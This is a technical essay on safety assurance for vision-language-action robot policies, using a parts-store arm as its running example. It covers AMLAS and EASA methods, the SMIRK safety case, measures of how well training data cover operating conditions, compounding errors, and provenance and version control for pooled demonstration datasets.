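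A smaller problem is setting a measurable requirement. For a pedestrian detector, Hawkins and colleagues can require that the box drawn around each person be no more than 10% larger than necessary. A VLA that outputs only movements draws no box, so when the arm comes too close to someone's hand, the company can't easily tell whether the policy missed the hand or detected it and moved anyway. The company may therefore not know which data to add.

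The branch also omits the written instruction, which can itself create a hazard. For example, a colleague might tell the robot to put a box on a shelf that somebody else is reaching into. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods lack argument templates for hazards created by users' instructions. It adds one template for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for carrying out safe ones, and applies both to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. The parts-store company could adapt these templates, but they cover how the system handles instructions and would not fix the argument about training data.

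### A complete case: the SMIRK pedestrian detector

No one appears to have published a full AMLAS case for a VLA-controlled arm. The most detailed independent example is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), which presents the whole safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system the team built for a simulated car. The team also published the code and data. Radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters uses a camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data to prevent braking for objects such as traffic cones.

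The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, AMLAS required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, and Borg and colleagues describe the resulting safety case as large.

They wrote 20 data requirements: seven for relevance, seven for completeness, three for balance and three for accuracy. One requires the data to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and another requires the labels to enclose the whole person. A table links the data requirements to the safety requirements they serve, so a reader can look up which data are meant to support a given safety requirement.

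All the images are synthetic. Scripts placed eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, varying speed, direction and position, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones. Much of the data evidence was easy to produce because the simulator supplied exact labels and the team could check relevance largely by reviewing the scripts. The team set the proportions of men, women and children to resemble those in fatal Swedish pedestrian accidents, then increased the share of women to reduce possible bias.

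Simulation limited the variety of the data. The network learned from only three human figures, and the verification team tested it on three others, including the only child. Borg and colleagues also found that simulation limited the examples of non-pedestrians, because an object appears in a simulated scene only if somebody scripts it. A camera in a parts store, by contrast, would record coats on hooks, reflections and half-open boxes without anybody planning them.

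On the verification data, the two networks together correctly detected pedestrians in 94.4% of images within 80 metres, against a target of 93%. Without the anomaly detector, false detections were twice as frequent as the requirement allowed. Adding it brought them well below the limit but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still under the permitted 7%. An assessor would want to examine this trade-off between avoiding needless braking and detecting pedestrians. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the car braked every time but hit two people who had started close to it.

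SMIRK is good evidence that a small team can complete AMLAS when it controls everything. The team trained the pedestrian detector without pretrained weights, and its scripts can regenerate every image. Borg and colleagues expect data management and deployment to change most in a version for a real vehicle. Data management would change even more for a VLA, because the smallest common models have about 400 times as many parameters as SMIRK's detector and most of their training data come from outside the development team.

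### How AMLAS compares with EASA's process

The two methods require much the same evidence about data but handle shortfalls differently. Under EASA's process, the company would have to report that it had not met the objective for data verification. Under AMLAS, it could explain why the shortfall doesn't undermine the safety claim, and an assessor could accept the explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts this flexibility as a benefit, because developers can use the methods that best suit their system.

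AMLAS therefore allows more ways to argue that a robot foundation model is safe. The company could argue, for example, that the pool taught the arm to grasp boxes and that its behaviour near people comes from the staged local demonstrations. It could support this by testing the policy near dummy hands before and after fine-tuning. If the arm kept its distance from the hands after fine-tuning but not before, the results would give the argument some support, although only for situations like those tested.

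The drawback of AMLAS is that the developer chooses the reasons as well as the evidence. AMLAS sets no minimum number of examples per combination and no limit on how many gaps a developer may justify instead of filling, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same data. EASA also lets applicants choose their measures of coverage, which narrows the difference. But an unmet objective stays on EASA's list, whereas in a long AMLAS argument it can become just one paragraph of justification.

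Unlike EASA's representative data, AMLAS verification data should concentrate on difficult conditions, so a failure rate measured on the AMLAS data doesn't estimate how often the arm will fail in ordinary use. The company therefore needs both kinds of test. A sensible approach is to organise the case with AMLAS and use EASA's objectives to check it for gaps.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for requiring evidence that is expensive to produce, focusing on development rather than operation, and relying on manual work with few supporting tools. A company that fine-tunes its robot policy every month would face all three problems.

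### Can a tidy argument hide weak evidence?

When every claim in a diagram has a document beneath it, a busy assessor may not open the documents. This happened with an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case failed to identify serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Templates can add to the risk. Paterson and colleagues recommend them but warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

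One of SMIRK's written requirements allows the system to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive images in at most 1% of such sequences, but the table of results applies a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector running, the figure on the verification data was 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the 1% in the requirement. The system was nevertheless judged to have met all its requirements.

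The same example answers much of this objection, because a reader can find the discrepancy: the requirement, the limit and the result carry the same label and are all public. If the team had published only its overall detection rate, nobody outside could have noticed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says more generally that writing out an explicit argument is a useful way to stress-test a risk assessment.

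An assessor can also judge how much confidence each claim deserves, separately from whether the argument is complete. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats such assessments as characteristic of safety cases, along with updating the case throughout the system's life. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to the problem. In the parts store, an assessor might have high confidence in the count of local demonstrations and very little in the claim that the pool contains nothing harmful. If the safety argument needs both claims, good evidence for the count can't make up for the lack of confidence in the other claim.

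This reply works only if someone with no stake in the robot reads the evidence closely. Borg and colleagues made that possible by publishing everything. A robot maker with commercial data probably won't do that, so it would have to give an outside assessor access to the recordings and logs as well as the finished argument.

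## Defining working conditions and measuring how well the data cover them

Before anyone can judge whether 3,000 demonstrations cover the parts store, the company has to specify in the ODD which conditions they should cover. This is harder for a VLA than for a network with a few numerical inputs. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the input at each moment as camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. Some policies also receive information from the recent past. Each part can be ordinary while the combination is new, for example when the cameras show a low shelf but the arm is still stretched out towards the top one.

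### Writing the conditions as a table

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) list operating conditions in a table, using a format adapted from a standard for automated driving. They sort the conditions into scenery (things that don't move), environment, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. For a learned component, they add a group of conditions that come from the rest of the system, such as its sensors. Each row has a range of values and a qualifier, "include" or "exclude". Two more columns give the distribution of values the developer expects in use and the sensor that supplies the data.

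For the parts store, the table could look like this, with each included range split into five levels:

| Group | Parameter | Qualifier | Values | Basis for expected distribution | Sensor or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Shelf height | Include | Five shelves, 0.2 to 1.8 m | Stock records | Store plan |
| Scenery | Shelf fullness | Include | 0 to 100% | Stock records | Cameras |
| Environment | Light at the shelf | Include | 300 to 800 lux | A week of readings | Light meter, during recording only |
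| Environment | Night lighting | Exclude | Any | None needed | Lighting controls |
| Dynamic elements | Box mass | Include | 0 to 15 kg | Stock records | Order system |
| Dynamic elements | Box surface | Include | Plain, printed, taped, film-wrapped, dusty | Inspection of stock | Cameras |
| Dynamic elements | Distance from gripper to nearest person | Include | 0 to 5 m | Count in the aisles | Cameras |
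| System | Displacement of gripper camera | Include | 0 to 5 mm | Calibration records | Calibration target |
| System | Arm posture at the start | Include | Five regions of joint positions | Trial runs | Joint sensors |
| System | Instruction | Include | Five kinds of request | Order-system logs | Text input |
| System | Last two seconds | Include | Moving, at rest, failed grasp, paused for a person, restarted by staff | Trial runs | Robot log |

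The developer starts with the conditions for the whole system and translates them into the component's inputs. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, Werner and colleagues replaced the two aircraft's altitudes with the difference between them. Similarly, the company records a person's distance from the gripper instead of their position in the aisle. Some parameters, such as light level, are not direct inputs to the policy, but somebody still has to measure them during recording to know which conditions the demonstrations contain.

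Werner and colleagues treat unlisted conditions as having no effect on the system, and require the developer to check that assumption. Lighting is one condition that could be wrongly left out. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. The demonstrations were recorded at roughly 500 lux, and most tests took place at 117 to 394 lux. In the dimmer light, one group of policies moved the arm in only 2 of 50 attempts, compared with 16 of 50 for the same policies in brighter light.

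To find missing rows, the company can check a published list of what varies between robot tasks. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies variations by whether they change the image, the instruction, the movement required, or some combination. That gives seven categories, divided into 22 kinds of variation. For example, a box of a new colour changes only the image, while a heavier box that looks the same changes only the movement. Adding "quickly" to the instruction changes both the instruction and the movement, and this variation deserves an entry in the ODD if the robot works in an aisle with people.

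The taxonomy has gaps for this purpose. None of its examples includes a person moving through the scene. It also defines a visual change by the images at the start of a task, so a colleague who steps out halfway through doesn't count as one. And it is defined for policies that observe the world through images, so the company has to add joint readings and recent history itself.

Joint readings can greatly affect how a policy performs outside its training conditions. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) compares ways of giving a policy the robot's own state. Outside the training conditions, the robot moved so dangerously with absolute values that the experimenters stopped the test and scored it zero. With values relative to the start of each attempt, the policy's score fell by only about a tenth. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of relative values, because the absolute version was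 already poor under familiar conditions and completed the task only once.

### Counting cells and pairs

The most direct way to measure completeness is to count the data points in each cell of a grid, a technique from EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Each parameter is one dimension of the grid. The developer divides each dimension into as many levels as necessary, and every combination of levels is a cell, or hypercube.

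The store's table has ten included parameters at five levels each, which makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 cells. Even if every demonstration fell into a different cell, the 3,000 local ones would fill only 0.03% of the grid, and a million would fill about 10%. Yet under the DLR method, "include" means that the component works in every combination of the included values. The company has therefore in effect declared that the component works in all of these cells, except any ruled out by a dependency such as "no heavy boxes on upper shelves".

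Pairs of parameters are far easier to cover than cells. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Each demonstration covers 45 of these combinations, one per pair. If the conditions were evenly spread, each combination would appear in about 120 of the 3,000 demonstrations. Nobody could cover all the cells, which is probably why EASA asks the applicant to evaluate the trained model "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" before closing verification.

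Conditions in a working store don't all occur equally often, though. Suppose a person is within a metre of the gripper in 3% of the demonstrations, and 2% begin just after a failed grasp. If the two are unrelated, fewer than two of the 3,000 demonstrations should include both, and the company will have to stage more that do.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. For example, the arm might overlook a hand only when the light is low, the box is wrapped in reflective film and a person is within a metre. The company could test each pair of these conditions without ever testing all three together. Covering every triple would mean 15,000 combinations. A sensible compromise is to cover pairs across the whole ODD and every combination of the few parameters that affect a particular hazard, as in the 81 combinations for a hand in a shelf.

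Covering a pair once also gives almost no information about how often the robot fails there. A few dozen well-chosen runs can include all 1,125 combinations, but getting the 299 failure-free runs for each combination that support a 1% limit on the failure rate would take at least 7,475 runs, or 83 hours at 40 seconds each. Those runs would still only provide evidence about broad levels, so they wouldn't rule out a problem at one particular brightness within a level.

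An assessor should examine how the developer chose the levels. With two levels per parameter instead of five, the grid shrinks to 1,024 cells, and the same 3,000 demonstrations could in principle cover every cell. The developer should therefore fix the levels before counting covered cells and give physical reasons for them, such as the brightness at which the camera image becomes noisy.

### Inputs that no table can describe

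Some of what a camera sees has no natural parameter. EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible image background, and warns that checking only simple parameters may be too shallow for such data.

One alternative is to measure distances in a learned feature space. A network φ turns each image, or each complete input, into a list of numbers, and similar inputs should end up close together. The company records *m* samples *y* during ordinary work in the store and asks how many have a training example *x* nearby:

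$$C_r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_i \lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(y_j)\rVert \le r\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the nearest training example is within distance *r* and 0 otherwise, so $C_r$ is the share of the store's situations that have a close match in the training data. The result depends on *r* and even more on φ. If φ is the policy's own backbone and maps a hand and a cardboard flap to the same point, the hand will count as covered. The company can check for this by photographing the same shelf with and without a hand in it. If φ places the two pictures less than *r* apart, the score is useless for the half-metre rule.

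Physical distances are easier to interpret where they exist. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes one for a gripper approaching an object, the distance from the gripper's position to the nearest position in the training demonstrations, with both positions measured relative to the object. It leaves out the gripper's orientation, so a gripper in a familiar position but turned the wrong way would look well covered.

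Distribution tests compare the proportions in the data with those expected in use. For simple parameters, EASA mentions standard tests such as chi-square, which divides each squared difference between observed and expected counts by the expected count, then adds up the results. Suppose the company expects equal work at all five shelf heights, and therefore 600 demonstrations at each, but has recorded 660 at the lowest, 540 at the highest and 600 at each of the others. The sum is 60²/600 + 60²/600 = 12. With five categories, a sum above 9.49 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the data fail the test. A very small data set passes easily because the test can detect only large differences in it, so a pass means little unless the data set also meets a sensible minimum size.

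Entropy measures how varied a data set is without reference to an expected distribution. Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, apply it to whole demonstrations. They calculate a similarity between every two demonstrations, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and put the values in a matrix *K*. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

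where the λ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n* and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The exponential of *H* works as an effective number of different demonstrations. If all 3,000 were identical it would be 1, and if they formed 20 equal groups of copies, with nothing in common between groups, it would be 20. An assessor could learn a lot from seeing 20 beside a claim of 3,000. But entropy has no connection to the ODD. Operators could move boxes in a thousand inventive ways in an empty aisle and produce a high entropy without recording a single person.

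The MLEAP project tested many such methods for EASA on three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP final report* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and finds that no tested method could isolate even some of them. The methods gave some results for tables of numbers and for images, but learned features of speech produced nothing helpful. This gives reason to doubt that a single feature space can measure how well data cover a VLA's combined inputs.

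The consortium dismissed few of the methods outright and considers them useful for structuring an assessment, but it found all of them "fuzzy", which is why EASA expects expert judgement. For the parts store, an expert will have to consider the score and decide whether the data are adequate. The company should record who made the decision and what they looked at. Ideally, a second expert would judge the same data without knowing the first one's answer.

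### Covering instructions by wording and meaning

Distance in feature space can help measure how varied the wording of instructions is, but it is a poor guide to their meaning. "Put the box next to Anna" and "put the box on Anna's side" may mean the same thing. "Put the box in front of Anna" and "put the box behind Anna" mean different things, but many networks that turn sentences into numbers would place them close together. This matters for safety because changing one word can make an instruction dangerous.

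The meaning of a request is easier to cover with a grid than its wording. The company can break each request into an action, an object, a destination and a manner, then count the demonstrations for each combination, as it does for light and shelf height. For wording, it can collect what staff type or say over a few weeks and check that the data include the common synonyms, abbreviations and typing errors.

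The company can't assume that the web-trained backbone will fill gaps in its training data. Gao and colleagues tested three openly available VLAs in 885 trials on a real robot and found that most changes to the instruction caused trouble, even though all three contain language models. Performance on one kind of purely linguistic change also didn't predict performance on another. The average correlation between kinds was −0.07, compared with 0.84 for purely visual changes. A robot that copes with synonyms may still fail when somebody describes a box by its size, so the company has to test the two separately.

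Gao and colleagues also mention a simpler option: if another program gives the robot a limited set of instructions, the company can worry much less about language. A parts store's existing order system could issue, say, 40 fixed sentences, and the company could cover every one. The company would lose the convenience of talking to the robot, but language would become one of the best-covered rows in the table.

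### Do coverage scores predict success?

A high coverage score would be more persuasive if robots trained on data with higher coverage reliably performed better. The evidence for this is mixed so far and comes from small experiments.

The crudest measure of coverage is the number of demonstrations. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports results for three policies on five simulated tasks. In many cases, success did not rise steadily as demonstrations were added, and sometimes it fell.

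Sirigiri and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 1.00 between a data set's entropy and success on a set of simulated tasks. These figures overstate the relationship, because the data sets also differed in size and larger sets tend to have higher entropy. When the sets were the same size, choosing demonstrations for high entropy clearly beat random choice on a task with a can, but made little difference on another task when demonstrations were few. On three of four real tasks, the selected subset beat the full data set.

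In *DiscoDemo*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also held the number of demonstrations fixed. They used each of seven methods to generate 3,000 successful demonstrations per task in simulation, then fine-tuned the same VLA on each set. Their own method rewards finding several different ways to do a task, and its data covered a broader range of situations. On a real robot, policies trained on that data succeeded 78% of the time on average, against 39% for the best alternative. This is the strongest result in favour of coverage, but the methods also produced different styles of movement, which may explain part of the gap.

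Cowling tested the most literal kind of coverage, the distance from each test position of the ball to the nearest position in training. With 12 demonstrations, the policies tended to do worse at positions further from the training data (a rank correlation of −0.53, where −1 would mean that success always fell with distance). With 200 demonstrations, every test position was within 11 millimetres of a training example and the relationship disappeared. Because there were only ten test positions, even the correlation with 12 demonstrations is only suggestive.

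The same experiment shows that a score calculated from the data alone cannot determine how well a policy will perform. Two VLAs trained on the same 200 demonstrations succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts, although any such score would be identical for both.

Success is also an imprecise measure of safety. Valle and colleagues had experts review 908 simulated runs that counted as successful, and in some of them the robot had hit objects or dropped them repeatedly. None of these studies tested whether coverage predicts that a robot will keep its distance from people. The company can reasonably record more demonstrations when a coverage score is low, but it would be unwise to test less because a score is high.

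### Frames, demonstrations and scenes

All these totals depend on what counts as one example. Consecutive frames in a recording are almost identical, so counting frames overstates the evidence. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 demonstrations of 40 seconds each contain 3.6 million frames. Cowling's 25 held-out demonstrations contained 13,372 frames but only 25 attempts at one task.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and observations within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

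$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 frames per demonstration and a correlation of 0.5, the 3.6 million frames are worth about 6,000 independent observations, or two per demonstration. For anything that stays the same throughout a demonstration, such as the height of the shelf, the correlation is 1 and the frames are worth exactly 3,000.

Counting frames can also make a distribution test fail over a small difference. If the company expected 20% of the frames from each of two shelves but got 20.1% from one and 19.9% from the other, the chi-square sum would be 36 and the data would fail badly. With demonstrations as the unit, the same percentages would give a sum of 0.03 and the data would pass.

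Even counting demonstrations may overstate coverage. If the operators rearranged the shelves only once every 50 demonstrations, the company would have just 60 scenes, or different arrangements of place, objects, lighting and people. Cowling cites research by Lin and colleagues which found that a policy's ability to handle new places and objects depends far more on how many places and objects are in its training data than on the number of demonstrations. So the company should report frames, demonstrations and scenes separately, and count a demonstration at most once in any cell. The cell for a gloved hand on the top shelf contains only one scene if all four of its demonstrations show the same colleague on the same afternoon.

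### Errors that carry the robot outside the data

A robot policy's own errors can take it outside the covered conditions, even if nothing in the store changes. If the robot reaches two centimetres too far, its view changes slightly. Its demonstrators may never have produced that view, so its next movement may be worse. This doesn't happen in image classification, where a wrong answer has no effect on the next picture.

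Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes *T* decisions, and each one can add a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average probability that the policy departs from what the demonstrator would do, measured in situations that the demonstrator visits. The policy's expected total cost *J*(π) then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

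where *J*(π*) is the demonstrator's own cost.

Until its first mistake, the policy remains in situations that the demonstrator visits, where ε applies. After that, nothing in the training data guarantees good behaviour, so in the worst case the policy incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The total chance of a mistake over the task is at most ε*T*, and a mistake at the beginning can lead to a total cost of *T*. Multiplying this chance by this cost gives the bound ε*T*².

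Suppose a policy makes 500 decisions per task and departs from the demonstrator once in 100,000 decisions. If every mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number of extra spoiled steps per task would be 0.00001 × 500 = 0.005. If mistakes compound, the number can reach 0.00001 × 500² = 2.5, which is 500 times as many.

This is an upper limit, and real robots often recover. An arm that drifts by a few millimetres may correct itself at the next decision, particularly if the operators sometimes made and corrected the same error while recording. Producing movements in chunks also reduces the number of decisions, but it creates a different risk near people, because the policy doesn't respond to new images while it carries out a chunk. Both VLAs in Cowling's study executed 50 steps before planning again, which takes about 1.7 seconds at 30 steps a second.

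The company also can't easily show that ε is as small as in the example. As with the half-metre rule, verifying a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials without a mistake, and successive decisions in one demonstration aren't independent.

A count of demonstrations can miss a condition that none of them cover, as Cowling's most common failure shows. In 96% of attempts by one group of policies, the arm never left its resting position. No demonstration showed an arm that had waited too long and needed to start, because the operators always started. The demonstrations did include idle moments at the beginning, when staying still was correct. When Cowling removed those moments and retrained, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

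The company therefore needs to measure coverage again, using recordings of the trained policy running on the robot. It can run the robot in a closed-off aisle with dummies in place of people, log where the arm goes, and look for situations far from any demonstration. An operator can then take over in those situations and record what the robot should have done. The retrained policy will make different mistakes and reach different places, so the company has to repeat the process until new runs stop revealing situations missing from the data.

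## Recording where pooled demonstrations came from and which version was used

Nobody can count the conditions in a recording unless somebody noted them. For the pooled demonstrations, the parts-store company depends on whichever of the original laboratories' notes were not lost when other people converted, filtered and merged the files.

Three of EASA's objectives cover data origin and versioning. DA-04 includes origin and traceability among the data quality requirements. When the applicant verifies the data (DM-07), it should establish "unambiguous traceability" from the finished data sets to the source, including intermediate versions, and show that each operation is reproducible. CM-01 adds configuration management, which means giving every item a version, controlling changes to it and keeping old versions retrievable. The items include the collected data, the training, validation and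 test sets behind the frozen model, and all the tools that transformed the data, so conversion scripts need version numbers just as recordings do.

Under EASA's concession for outside data, the company could name a specific download of a public data set as the data's origin. It would still have to explain what happened to the data before the download, which is harder for some pools than for others.

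### How the open pools came together

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled 60 existing data sets from 34 laboratories and converted them to one file format, RLDS, which stores each demonstration as a sequence of steps. To train their own models, they reduced every robot's action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening. But they left each robot's coordinate frame as it was, and the numbers could stand for absolute positions, relative positions or velocities, so the same seven numbers can produce very different movements on two robots.

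DeepMind (2023) keeps the description of each contributed data set in an online spreadsheet. It releases the data under a CC-BY licence, which allows reuse with attribution, but supplies everything "as is", without warranties. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* reports that the pool is hard to use because its language and action metadata are noisy. The pool has also grown under the same name, and *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that it contains more than 70 data sets and two million demonstrations.

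DROID is much better documented. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 people at 13 institutions recorded demonstrations on identical hardware, following one protocol. Each demonstration's record identifies who steered the robot and includes a success mark, camera calibration and the commands in several formats. Crowd workers later added up to three written instructions to each. The release contains 76,000 successful demonstrations and about 16,000 failures. A company that named DROID as the source of its data could explain much of how that data was collected and labelled. It would also learn that the protocol was designed to prevent mistakes such as "teleoperator in camera view". Keeping people out of view is sensible for teaching a robot to handle objects, but the company needs demonstrations with people in them.

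Many newer pools combine older ones. *Being-H0.5* (2026) draws about 14,000 hours from Open X-Embodiment, AgiBot World, RoboMIND and other sets, removes duplicates and keeps 30% of the frames. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes a corpus of about 38,100 hours, of which some 24,800 come from 1,933 hours of video of people's hands. Software replaced the hands with robot arms, once for each of 15 robots. If one of the original videos has the wrong label, the developer has to find up to 15 videos made from it.

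### Known defects and their effects

In BridgeData V2, one of the sets in Open X-Embodiment, the first action of every demonstration was all zeros. Policies trained on this data could learn to begin a task by doing nothing, and froze. The OpenVLA developers removed the zero actions before training. They couldn't fix RT-2-X, which O'Neill and colleagues had trained on the pool, because the model was closed and they had no way to retrain it. Summary statistics would hardly show the error, because it affected only one step per demonstration.

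DROID has a similar problem with idle steps, partly because its operators used virtual-reality controls. openpi's *Training on DROID*, a set of instructions for fine-tuning π0.5, reports that filtering the data significantly improves performance. Its list of steps to keep is valid only for version 1.0.1 of the data. Version 1.0.0 has written instructions for only 30,000 demonstrations, while 1.0.1 has them for about 75,000. "Trained on DROID" is therefore not enough to identify the data. Reported sizes also differ, with the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) giving 92,000 demonstrations and the Qwen report about 95,000.

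Timing errors are harder to notice. A command should precede or coincide with the movement it causes. The Qwen team estimated the delay between the two in each recording, corrected for it, then checked whether the commands and movements went in the same direction. In RoboMIND's data from UR-type arms, 81% of demonstrations failed this check. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports a delay of about one second in AgiBot World Beta, along with inconsistent gripper units. If a policy learned from such data to react a second late, an arm moving at half a metre a second would cross the half-metre margin before responding.

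Human inspection doesn't catch all of this. According to *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), quality-control staff reviewed videos against twelve criteria, including unintended contact and irregular motion. The ZERITH team still found corrupted files in RoboMIND and action values that duplicated the robot's state. Such duplication isn't visible in a video, and a policy trained on it may learn to command the arm to stay where it is.

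Calibration errors can make a policy fail even if it learned from good demonstrations. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a robot whose calibration didn't match that of the training data failed all 30 trials. Training on data with mixed calibrations gave 66.7% success when some of the data matched the robot in use and 26.7% when none did. Offsets that averaged zero did not cancel out, and success was only 20%. The parts-store company should record the calibration version with every demonstration, or it won't know which demonstrations match the arm after its next service.

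Wrong labels are common too. *RoboAtom* (2026), which divides demonstrations into short labelled actions, lists errors in the original annotations among its main problems. It reports checking 20 demonstrations by hand for each combination of data set and robot. A sample that small can reveal frequent errors, but even if all 20 demonstrations were correct, the true error rate could still be almost 14% at 95% confidence.

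All these defects were accidental, but Li and colleagues warn that demonstrations from unvetted sources also give an attacker a chance to corrupt a policy deliberately.

### What the buyer of a closed model learns

Someone who buys a finished model may learn only the names of some training data sets, or nothing about the data at all. Even when the weights can be downloaded, the exact training recipe may not be available. For example, openpi describes its DROID training recipe as an approximate reproduction of the original, with small differences in data loading and in the form of the actions. Documentation for the backbone, discussed in a later section, is usually even less detailed.

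EASA asks an applicant to assess the impact of reusing a trained model before integrating it (RU-01), including whether adequate technical documentation exists and whether licences restrict the use. For off-the-shelf models, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives. If that documentation is insufficient, the applicant must meet those objectives itself, which it cannot do without the data or the training code.

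It is best to deal with this before signing the contract, when the company could ask for a list of the data set versions, the hours used from each, the filters and the known defects, and for notice of any changes. A supplier that regards the list as a trade secret could deposit it with a third party and give the company a content hash of it. After an accident, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that the deposited list had not been altered.

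### What to record and freeze

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. To identify a whole data set, the company hashes each file, joins the codes in a fixed order and hashes the result:

$$H = h\big(h(f_1)\,\Vert\,h(f_2)\,\Vert\,\dots\,\Vert\,h(f_n)\big)$$

Here *h* is the hash function, the *f* are the files and ∥ means joining. Anyone who has the 64-character code *H* can check that a stored copy is exactly the one used in training. But two differently compressed videos of the same demonstration produce different codes, so every demonstration also needs a permanent identifier that is kept when files are converted. When DROID's maintainers released better calibrations, they had to publish a separate table matching file paths to identifiers, because the converted data set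 contained only the paths.

For each local demonstration, the company should record:

- the permanent identifier, a pseudonym for the operator, and whether the task succeeded;
- the robot's serial number, its gripper, the joint and camera calibration versions, and the joint readings at a reference pose;
- the versions of the control and recording software;
- the units, the coordinate frame, any delay between cameras and joints, and whether actions are absolute, relative or velocities;
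- the value of each parameter in the operational design domain, including the distance to the nearest person;
- the written instruction and who, or which program, wrote it;
- whether the operator watched through the robot's cameras or stood beside it.

Existing metadata standards provide some of the fields. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) points to PROV, a vocabulary for recording how one item derives from another, and to DCAT and Dublin Core for describing data sets, their creators and dates. It also finds that these vocabularies lack many properties robotics needs. *Curate, Connect, Inquire* (2025) offers a data model with fields for the robot, its sensors and control, and the conditions of the experiment. Keeping such records is also feasible for large pools. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) organised source, robot type, cameras, sampling frequency and cleaning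 flags while converting each data set.

The company then freezes a snapshot of everything used in training. Storage is manageable, since DROID takes up 1.8 terabytes and a 10,000-hour pool with similar images should need some tens of terabytes. Links to someone else's server are a poor substitute because the owner can change or remove the files. The snapshot should also include the software. *pi0.5 folding*, the description of a policy for folding laundry, identifies the exact versions of the base model, data set and code. Its developer still had to train from a local copy of the base model because the model predated a change in the training software.

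The processing log matters as much as the files. Filters should mark unsuitable data rather than delete it, so that a wrongly rejected recording can be restored. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) took this approach with a collection of about 10,200 hours. If another AI model filtered or labelled the data, the company should save that model's outputs, because the step can't be repeated if the supplier withdraws the model.

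The log should also record the mixing weights, which set how often training draws on each source. The OpenVLA developers gave DROID a weight of 10% and dropped it for the final third of training because the model was fitting it poorly. DROID therefore supplied about 6.7% of the examples overall, but a list of data sets would show neither that share nor the removal.

Many policies output movements on a scale from −1 to 1, and software converts these to real distances using ranges calculated from the training data. The small file that stores these ranges is easy to forget, but the company should keep and version it with the weights, because loading a different file changes how far the robot moves. For example, an output of 0.5 moves the gripper 2.5 centimetres if the range is −5 to 5 centimetres, but 5 centimetres if the range is −10 to 10.

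### What to reopen after a change

EASA sets out which objectives an applicant must revisit when it reuses an approved model in changed circumstances. Applied to the parts store, its table of changes comes to this:

| Change | Example | Data work to reopen | Other work to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A second store | Limits of the operational design domain; collection, labelling, preparation, allocation and verification | Most training and model-testing objectives |
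| Application | Unpacking boxes as well as moving them | The same, plus the data quality requirements | All training and model-testing objectives |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | Closing check only | All training and model-testing objectives, then conversion for the robot's computer |
| Computer that runs the model | A new computer in the robot's base | Closing check only | Conversion for the new computer and tests on it |

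Configuration management applies in all four cases. Where the table expects no change, the applicant can take credit for the earlier work.

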